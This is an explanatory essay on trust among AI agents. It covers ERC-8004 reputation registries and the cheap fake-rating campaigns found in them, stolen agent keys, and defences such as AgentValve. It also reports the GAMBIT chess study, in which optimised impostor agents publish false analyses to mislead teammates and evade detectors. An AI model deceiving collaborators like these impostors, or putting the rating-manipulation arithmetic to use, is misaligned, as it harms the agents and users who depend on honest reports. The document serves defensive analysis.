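A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Programs stored on it, called smart contracts, accept new entries in return for a small fee. ERC-8004 defines three such programs.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number in the form of an NFT, a token that its owner can sell or give away. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses. According to the standard published by Ethereum, none of this can guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

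The Reputation Registry stores feedback on agents. A client submits a number, up to two tags that describe what the number measures, and optionally a link to a file with evidence such as a proof of payment. The contract reads the client's address from the transaction, so nobody can leave a rating in another client's name without that client's key. It also rejects ratings from the agent's owner or operators, but it doesn't check whether the client ever used the agent.

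The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the client's task. The contracts now in use do not require this. Authorisation would have kept strangers from attacking an agent's score, but it would not have stopped an operator from authorising its own fake clients.

A client can revoke its own rating, which marks the rating as withdrawn without deleting it. Revocation seems to have been rare at first: Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found no revocations among 980 ratings from 197 addresses. Anyone can also attach a response to a rating, for example to show that the agent gave a refund.

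Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes an explorer, a website for browsing the registries, that excludes revoked ratings from an agent's average but lowers the agent's reliability score if clients often retract ratings. This rule might create a new attack, in which a stranger lowers the score of a competitor's agent by praising it many times and then withdrawing the praise.

Quicknode also warns that a thief with a reviewer's key can post ratings from the reviewer's address, and that the reviewer can't retract them. The claim about retraction seems too pessimistic. The contract checks only the address, so a reviewer who still has a copy of the key should be able to revoke the thief's ratings, though the thief can also revoke the reviewer's honest ones.

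The Validation Registry is for checking the work itself. According to Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, an agent asks a named validator to examine a particular piece of work, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the task, which could reveal bad work that satisfied clients had missed. However, nobody had deployed the registry on the three blockchains covered by the largest study of ERC-8004 when the study ended.

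### What the registries contained

That study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), collected every identity and reputation entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
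| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. These agents were counted whether or not the service responded, although the study's abstract calls the services "live".

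Many of the rest were empty entries. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file, and a single transaction could create as many as 182 agents. On BSC, most agents had a valid file, but tens of thousands shared one description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". Some bulk registration is legitimate. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, presumably those of its users.

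The scores also don't seem to measure a stable quality of the agent. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets were uncorrelated. The narrow range on BSC would weaken any correlation, but a client who checked the same agent on both chains could still see very different scores.

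### How sure the flags are

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent each reviewer that currency, then grouped and flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same account.

Someone who creates a hundred fake reviewers has to fund their wallets, so a common source of first funding is a sensible warning sign. But it doesn't show that one person controls the wallets. An exchange that pays out to many customers, or a platform that covers new users' first fees, would leave the same trail. The method ignores funding from smart contracts to avoid some false matches, but exchanges often pay from ordinary accounts. The groups are only "candidate" campaigns in the body of the study, but the abstract says that the reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior".

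The behaviour of the largest groups is much better evidence of coordination. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total, and 73.2% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. This operator had sent the money through a smart contract, so the main method would have missed the group. A careful attacker could do the same, so the flags probably miss some coordinated reviewers as well as catching some innocent ones.

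Alchemy recommends giving more weight to reviews with a payment receipt. On Base, 770 ratings declared one, but 713 of these came from flagged reviewers, the same proportion as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared receipt means little, because the registry doesn't verify it. But they also matched 669 of the receipts to real payments, nearly all of them through one marketplace's escrow account. At least 612 ratings from flagged reviewers were therefore linked to real payments. The coordinated reviewers may have paid for real transactions or copied other people's receipts. Alternatively, the marketplace may have funded its customers' wallets, causing the method to flag genuine customers.

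The flags are therefore strong evidence that a few parties produced most of the ratings on BSC, where 45 flagged wallets wrote 96.3% of them, but weaker evidence against any one reviewer. Ethereum looks healthier, since unflagged reviewers wrote most of the ratings there and 84.2% of rated agents would keep at least one rating if those from flagged reviewers were removed.

Coordinated ratings sometimes lowered agents' scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 on BSC. The BSC result might reflect attacks on competitors, or just software that gave nearly every agent a 70.

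### What a fraction of a cent buys

Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a score at $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base, which is the fee for posting one rating. For the median agent they tested, one extra rating of 100 raised a plain average from below 90 to at least 90.

One rating can do this because most agents have so few. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of extra 100s needed to reach a target *t* is

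*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up

An agent with 4 ratings that average 88 needs one more rating (4 × 2 / 10 = 0.8, rounded up). An agent with 50 ratings that average 80 needs 50 more, which would cost about 14 cents at Base's prices.

The contracts don't limit ratings to 100, because the same field can also hold response times or revenue in dollars. A single rating of 590 would therefore have the same effect on the second agent as the fifty 100s. A single rating can also lower an average. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

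These prices apply only to the unfiltered average. The standard warns against using that average, and software is supposed to choose which reviewers to count. Quicknode, for example, ignores values outside 0 to 100 and gives less weight to wallets with little history, so fooling a service like this would cost more.

It is also unclear how much an attacker could gain. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total. That is 259 times the cost of one rating, but it measures the agent's past earnings, not how much someone could steal by faking ratings. The study didn't investigate whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money.

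### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

1. Apply one standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it.
2. Give every tag a fixed unit and range, so that software never averages dollars with percentages.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or trimmed average, and cap each reviewer's influence. One reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
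4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. At least 98.7% of ratings on each chain had no such reference.
5. Make influence more expensive when more is at stake, for example with a deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute goes against them.
6. Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

The researchers didn't build or test these defenses, and some would be easy to get around if adopted alone. Using the median rating limits the effect of one extreme rating, but an attacker could still outvote four honest ratings with five fake ones. If reviewers must prove they paid the agent, an attacker can pay their own agent and lose only the fees. Once attackers know that a shared funder reveals which wallets are linked, they can fund their wallets separately. Requiring a deposit from each reviewer is harder to get around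 because every fake reviewer ties up real money, but it would also discourage honest clients from leaving ratings.

### Limiting trust by flow

AgentValve makes the number of fake accounts irrelevant. It records how much each agent trusts others, measured in money. A few agents that the design assumes are honest provide the initial trust, and more builds up as buyers report that they are satisfied with their purchases. A buyer can pay a stranger only through a chain of trust, for example when the buyer trusts an agent that trusts the stranger. A payment through one chain can't exceed the unused trust along it, but a buyer can combine several chains.

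Suppose an attacker controls 10,000 fake accounts, and only two honest agents trust any of them, one with 3 units and the other with 2. Every payment from an honest agent to the attacker has to use some of those 5 units. If one fake account receives 3, the other 9,999 can receive only 2 between them. The fake accounts can build trust in one another by passing payments in circles, but this doesn't increase what they can receive from honest agents. By contrast, if a rating system allowed each well-rated account to receive 5 units, the attacker could collect 50,000.

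Zhang, Luo and Kate proved this limit mathematically and ran simulations with up to 10,000 fake accounts. Under two rules based on ratings, the amount an attacker could take grew in proportion to the number of accounts, while under AgentValve it stayed at the limit. The simulations show that the design behaves as the proof requires, but they don't show how well it would work against real attackers.

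When a buyer pays, AgentValve reserves the trust that the payment used. If the buyer is satisfied, AgentValve releases the reserved trust and increases the buyer's direct trust in the seller by the amount of the payment. If the buyer complains, AgentValve destroys the reserved trust. If the buyer doesn't respond by a deadline, AgentValve releases the reserved trust but doesn't increase the direct trust.

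The limit of 5 therefore caps what honest agents can lose at one moment, not their total losses over time. If buyers don't notice that they have been cheated before the deadline, the attacker can take another 5, and after ten such rounds they would have lost 50. The attacker could also do 5 units of honest work first, which would raise the limit to 10. Zhang, Luo and Kate acknowledge that trust can grow and that repeated losses are possible.

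New sellers can buy initial trust by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. This addresses the problem of cheap new names, since an agent that cheats and starts again has to pay as much as it could immediately steal under the new name. Honest newcomers have to pay the fee too.

The larger drawback is that many honest payments may fail. In a network of 1,055 accounts built from real Ethereum transfers, 44 of 100 sampled payments had no route with enough trust. Even with the loosest limits on route length, AgentValve let only 50 through. In a dense simulated network of 8,192 accounts, it could handle all the sampled payments. Real agents aren't yet densely connected. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that they rarely rate one another and that the feedback network is sparse.

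A forum could limit votes in a similar way. Zhang, Luo and Kate cite SumUp, an earlier system that did this for online voting. If honest accounts extended 5 votes' worth of trust to the attacker's side, 10,000 fake accounts could add at most 5 votes to a post.

### When a thief takes a trusted account

A thief who takes over an account with a good reputation doesn't need fake reviewers. Under ERC-8004, the thief's control depends on which key they steal. Quicknode's guide to the identity registry (2026) explains that each agent has two addresses. The agent's wallet signs its everyday actions, while the owner's address controls the identity and can transfer it or appoint a new wallet. If a thief steals only the wallet's key, the owner can appoint another wallet, but a thief with the owner's key can transfer the identity to themselves.

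When an identity is transferred, the registry clears the agent's payment address but keeps its ratings. Ethernal, which makes a blockchain explorer, notes that the ratings belong to the agent's number, not its current owner. A thief or a buyer therefore inherits the full score. RNWY also objects that buyers inherit the score, though it has an interest in saying so because it provides identities that can't be transferred.

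Banning transfers would stop sales but not theft, since a thief can use a copied key without transferring the identity. Unless the system offered another way to recover, a ban could even help the thief, because HarborBot's owner could not use the obvious remedy for a copied key, which is to move the identity to a new address.

A long record also protects a thief who takes over an agent and starts giving bad advice. If this happened to the agent with 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, and every victim left an honest zero, it would take 171 victims to bring the average below 90. A median would stay near 100 until the zeros outnumbered the good ratings, so a change that makes scores harder to fake can also make them slower to reveal a theft. If the average covered only the latest 20 ratings, two zeros would bring it below 90, but an attacker could replace all 20 with fakes for about 5 cents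 on Base.

Better defences against fake ratings could also make theft more common. A good score now costs only a few cents to fake, so hardly anyone needs to steal one. If the proposed repairs raised that cost to $500, stealing a key for $100 would be cheaper. Scores that work in more places are also more valuable to steal. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes to connect an agent's separate identities on different blockchains. Its author has one agent with three separate scores. Combining them would be convenient, but a thief might then need only one key to exploit all three.

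AgentValve only partly limits the damage from a hijacked account. Suppose that 40 clients each trust HarborBot with 25 units, or 1,000 in total, and that the attacker from the earlier example steals its key. HarborBot is now on the attacker's side, so the most that honest agents can lose at one moment rises from 5 to 1,005, an increase that the attacker couldn't achieve with 10,000 fake accounts. AgentValve still limits the loss, which an ordinary reputation score doesn't, but the limit is highest for the accounts that thieves most want. Zhang, Luo and Kate don't mention stolen accounts in their threat model.

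### Freezing a score after a key change

One possible response is to stop counting an account's reputation for a while whenever its key or owner changes. A thief who transferred HarborBot's identity to themselves would then have to wait before using its score, which would give the real operator time to warn clients.

A freeze would be expensive for honest operators. If HarborBot's reputation brings in $100 a day and a freeze lasts 14 days, changing the key would cost its operator $1,400. If the operator expects a theft to cost $20,000, changing the key is worthwhile only when they think the chance that someone has copied it is above 7%. Without the freeze, they would change it at the slightest suspicion. The rule would encourage operators to keep using keys that a thief might have, and reader agents would bear part of the risk.

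Routine key rotation makes this worse, since an operator who replaced the key every day would never get out of the freeze. The rule would need to exempt changes approved with a recovery key or committed to in advance, because a thief with only the everyday key couldn't fake either one. It could then apply to unexplained changes and to sales. It still wouldn't stop a thief who copies the key and never changes it.

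Discounting old ratings is gentler, but it gives readers limited protection. If HarborBot has 300 ratings with an average of 95, and each counts half as much after an unexplained change, the average is still 95, so the thief's first victims see the same score as before. The discount only makes the score fall faster afterwards, so that 9 ratings of zero bring it below 90 instead of 17. To protect the first victims, the system would have to lower the score itself or limit what the account can do.

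Explorers could instead show when an account earned its ratings. ERC-8004 already makes the dates of ratings, transfers and wallet changes public, so this would need no change to the standard. HarborBot's entry might read "95 from 300 ratings, 4 of them since the wallet changed on 3 November". An honest operator would keep the full record, and a reader agent could decide how much of it to count. It might count all 300 ratings when HarborBot reports a delayed ship, but a cautious reader would count only the last 4 before installing software on HarborBot's advice.

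## Spotting an impostor by what it says: a chess experiment

If a thief copies HarborBot's key and never replaces it, the account's record shows no change of wallet or owner. The thief's posts carry valid signatures and HarborBot's full reputation. Their timing doesn't identify the thief either, as the search for who was posting on Moltbook showed, so detection has to rely on the content of the posts.

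Supercomputing researchers have the same problem with hijacked agents. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes continuously checking whether an agent's behaviour fits its authorised role. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) similarly argues that an agent should be limited to its delegated task rather than to whatever the user account permits.

This is harder on a forum, where a false report of a closed port looks much like a true one. Engineers have long known how to make a group of computers tolerate a few faulty members, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that those methods assume each member's behaviour is predictable and can be verified by the others, neither of which is true of language models.

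### How the chess games worked

*GAMBIT* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studied impostors in a task where a computer can score every decision. Four agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, played chess as a team. On each turn, the chess engine Stockfish offered them up to four moves of different quality. Each agent analysed one move, read the others' analyses and recommended a move. The team then voted.

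In some games, one of the four was an impostor. It privately assessed its move, published a false analysis and argued for a weaker move. The researchers optimised the impostors over several rounds to do more damage and avoid detection. For the hardest tests, they chose 20 of the most damaging strategies from a set not used to train their detector.

The team played 20 games in each setting, from the same 20 openings, against a version of Stockfish limited to the strength of a national-level player. Each side made up to 20 moves after the opening, and the full-strength engine then scored the position in centipawns. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn, so +100 means the team is about one pawn ahead and −300 means it is behind by about a bishop or a knight. The researchers treat a difference of 100 as important at this level. An agent playing alone had a median score of 0.

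| Setting | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No impostor | +198 | +270.7 |
| No impostor, but agents warned of one | +46.5 | +159.2 |
| Strongest impostors | −284.5 | −58.9 |
| Strongest impostors, agents warned | +145 | +246.3 |
| Strongest impostors, outside detector reports to the agents | +30.5 | −28.4 |
| Strongest impostors, outside detector silently removes suspects | +262 | +221.3 |

The strongest impostors set the team back 482.5 centipawns, or nearly five pawns. Most of this loss was due to deception. When the researchers instead replaced one agent with an honest but very weak player, the median was still +91.

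On teams with an impostor, agreement also became a bad sign. Their unanimous choices were on average 80 centipawns worse than the best move available, compared with 19 for honest teams, because a unanimous vote often meant that the impostor had persuaded everyone. Doug and Mira's agreement about Andy's account was similarly unreliable because both had relied on the same source.

### What the warning did

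Agents who were warned that one of them might be an impostor tended to treat this as a certainty and search for a culprit. In one game without an impostor, three honest agents accused different teammates because of mistakes in their analyses. In another, an agent noticed that its own analysis was absurd and concluded that it must be the impostor. Warned agents also used 57% more thinking tokens (units of text in a model's private reasoning) per turn.

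A warning did similar harm in a different task. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on one number. With no saboteur present, groups running on Qwen3-14B reached a valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when the instructions didn't mention saboteurs, and in 59.1% when the instructions said saboteurs might exist.

In the chess games, however, the same kind of warning was very useful when there was an impostor, raising the median from −284.5 to +145. Whether to warn agents therefore depends on how likely an impostor is.

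### The break-even point

Let *p* be the chance that a team contains a strong impostor. Medians can't strictly be averaged, but treating them as averages gives a useful illustration:

expected score without a warning = 198(1 − *p*) − 284.5*p*

expected score with a warning = 46.5(1 − *p*) + 145*p*

A needless warning costs 198 − 46.5 = 151.5 centipawns, and a justified one gains 145 + 284.5 = 429.5. The two expected scores are equal when

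*p* = 151.5 / (151.5 + 429.5) = 151.5 / 581 ≈ 26%

At *p* = 10%, the team would score about 150 without a warning and 56 with one. At 50%, it would score about −43 without a warning and 96 with one.

The break-even point changes with the measure and the impostor:

| Measure | Cost of a needless warning | Gain from a justified warning | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median final score, strongest impostors | 151.5 | 429.5 | 26% |
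| Mean final score, strongest impostors | 111.5 | 305.2 | 27% |
| Average loss per move, strongest impostors | 6.8 | 8.4 | 45% |
| Median final score, earlier and weaker impostors | 151.5 | 188 | 45% |

Even the gain against the strongest impostors is uncertain, because the impostors followed different rules in the warned and unwarned games. They recommended an inferior move on 86% of turns in the unwarned games but only 77% in the warned ones. When they did, the team played that move 19.7% of the time without a warning and 17.5% with one. So the warning made agents only slightly harder to persuade, and some of its apparent benefit probably came from impostors giving bad advice less often.

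It is also unclear how much these defenses hurt play when there is no impostor. Without one, warned agents chose the best move about as often as unwarned agents (66.6% against 65.2%) but made serious errors more often (2.0% of moves against 0.8%). With only twenty games, luck could also matter a lot. In games without an impostor, adding the detector's report lowered the median from +198 to +93 centipawns, mostly because of a few terrible moves. But in the two impostor-free settings with a report, 16 of the 17 worst moves already had the most support before the agents saw it. If luck can produce a gap of about 100 centipawns, it may also explain part of the 151.5-centipawn difference.

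### A detector outside the discussion

The outside detector is a small language model with 3 billion parameters. It reads the four analyses and one agent's recommendation, estimates the probability that this agent is an impostor, and flags the agent if the estimate exceeds 50%. It flagged the strongest impostors in about 34% of their turns. In games without an impostor, it flagged an agent once in 3,184 checks.

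These flags were useful, but agents often misunderstood the report that contained them. With no impostor present, the report nearly always gave everyone a probability of zero. Some agents took this as proof that their teammates were good at chess, and others took it as a sign of guilt. Warned agents sometimes reasoned that if everyone else was at zero, they must be the impostor. Against the strongest impostors, teams that received both the warning and the report had a median of +31.5, compared with +145 for teams that received only the warning.

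Silent removal avoided these misunderstandings. The software excluded any agent the detector flagged for the rest of the game, without telling the others. This removed the impostor in roughly nine games out of ten, after seven moves on average. (The reported figure is 89%, which can't be exact for 20 games.) The software also removed one honest agent, after the impostor was already gone.

Much of this success depended on the impostor keeping the same name. In the silent-removal games, one agent was the impostor throughout, so a single correct flag ended the attack. In the other games in the first table, the role could pass to a different agent every turn. When the researchers let the role change and ignored flagged agents only for the current turn, the median was −171.5. Removal itself still seems to help, because when the impostor's name was fixed, a report to the agents did much worse,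 with a median of +46.5. But the researchers didn't test a fixed impostor without any defence, so removal can't be credited with the full improvement from −284.5 to +262.

A thief who takes over HarborBot resembles the fixed impostor, because its name makes the account worth stealing. A thief who has copied a whole database of keys can switch to another account each time one is removed.

### Whether agents should police themselves

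Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that agents shouldn't be responsible for detecting impostors among themselves, and they advise against warning agents about them. Their results don't support a conclusion this strong. Against the strongest impostors, warned agents had a slightly higher mean score (+246.3) than teams protected by silent removal (+221.3), although the difference is too small to favour either. Self-policing was also harder because the impostor changed during the game, so an agent that lied on one turn might be honest on the next. Agents that could watch one suspect for a whole game might do better, but nobody tested this.

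The researchers also argue that the agents' own model can't judge deception. When they asked Gemini to find impostors in complete discussions, it missed 61%. In a later test that asked about one agent at a time, it caught 87% but falsely accused 11% of honest agents. These false accusations were its main weakness in that test, because honest agents would be lost if each accusation led to a removal.

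The better argument for an outside detector is that it does almost no harm when there is no impostor. At one false flag in 3,184 checks, a 20-move game with four agents has about a 2.5% chance of losing an honest member. But the detector must already have learned to recognise such impostors. Without one, agents can only be warned or left unprotected, and warning them is better if impostors are common enough.

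*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a compromise in which agents report suspects and an outside check decides whether the reports are right. Reports from agents with good reputations count for more, and false reports lower an agent's reputation. However, a thief with HarborBot's key would also gain its reputation, and could use it to cast suspicion on honest accounts until checks exposed the false reports.

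### Telling every agent that keys have leaked

A forum that discovers its keys have leaked, as Moltbook did on 31 January, must decide whether to tell every agent. The 26% threshold applies to the chance that a particular discussion includes an impostor, not the chance that someone has stolen a key somewhere on the site.

If thieves control a fraction *q* of accounts at random, the chance that a four-agent discussion includes at least one stolen account is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴. This reaches 26% when *q* is about 7%, which would have been about 2,500 active accounts on Moltbook's busiest day. With only ten stolen accounts, the chance would be far below 26% across the site, but could easily exceed it in the few discussions where those accounts were active. By this calculation, the forum should warn only the agents in the affected discussions.

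The threshold also depends on the stakes. If *C* is the harm done by a needless warning and *B* is the benefit of a justified one, a warning is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *C* / (*B* + *C*). Suppose a needless warning delays a software update, which does 1 unit of harm, and a justified one prevents a malicious installation that would do 100. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1%.

A narrow warning therefore seems better than a general one. The forum could cancel the keys, notify operators and tell agents not to install software or send credentials on the advice of any post until operators have new keys. Ordinary discussion could continue, and agents would have less reason to look for a culprit. The chess study didn't test a narrow warning.

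Agents would need a way to authenticate this warning, as with a revocation notice, because a false warning could turn honest agents against one another.

### From chess to an open forum

The study covers one game, one main model and teams of four with at most one impostor, so its results may not apply to other tasks. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that a saboteur did little damage when teams ranked items for survival on the Moon or at sea. Teams tended to compromise, which diluted the saboteur's extreme ranking. A chess team has to choose one move, so it can't compromise in the same way.

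Chess moves can also be scored objectively. Stockfish can show that a persuasive argument led to a bad move, but often nobody can immediately check a forum post about a closed port. Training a detector for a forum is also harder, because someone must first establish which posts came from credential thieves.

*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an outside moderator on material derived from Moltbook. The moderator asks an agent up to three questions and estimates which hidden aim best explains the answers. It scored 0.736 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy, and 0.684 on material unlike its training data. It looks for covert promotion, propaganda, spam and attempts to extract information or actions, so it might miss a thief who only lies about shipping.

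Even a low rate of false alarms matters on a large forum. Moltbook received about 17,600 posts a day in early March. If thieves wrote one post in a thousand and the chess detector's error rates still applied, it would catch about 6 of their 18 posts and wrongly flag 5 or 6 genuine ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong. Even with ten labelled examples, Gemini wrongly flagged 6.4% of honest agents in the chess study. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,100 Moltbook posts a day.

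Detectors also become outdated. A simple classifier based on word pairs scored 0.99 out of 1 on the early impostors but 0.02 on later ones. The small language model's score fell less, from 0.94 to 0.62. Repetition may also make bad posts harder to spot. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that malicious and honest messages became harder to tell apart as agents echoed malicious content over several rounds.

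If a forum acts on a detector's decisions, the detector becomes another trust anchor. Whoever controls it can silence any account, and removing accounts without notice would hide both abuse and mistakes from other agents. In the chess games, the researchers knew who the impostor was, so they could count wrongful removals. A forum wouldn't know, so it would need independent reviewers and a way for operators to appeal.

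Removal also punishes the victim of a theft. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) separates quarantine, which temporarily limits an agent's influence, from penalties that can lead to a permanent restriction. Quarantine suits a hijacked HarborBot better because its operator could return after replacing the key. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to restore a compromised agent to normal operation. The method reads the model's internal activity, which a forum can't see when agents run on their operators' machines. The forum would have to contact HarborBot's operator through a separate recovery channel.
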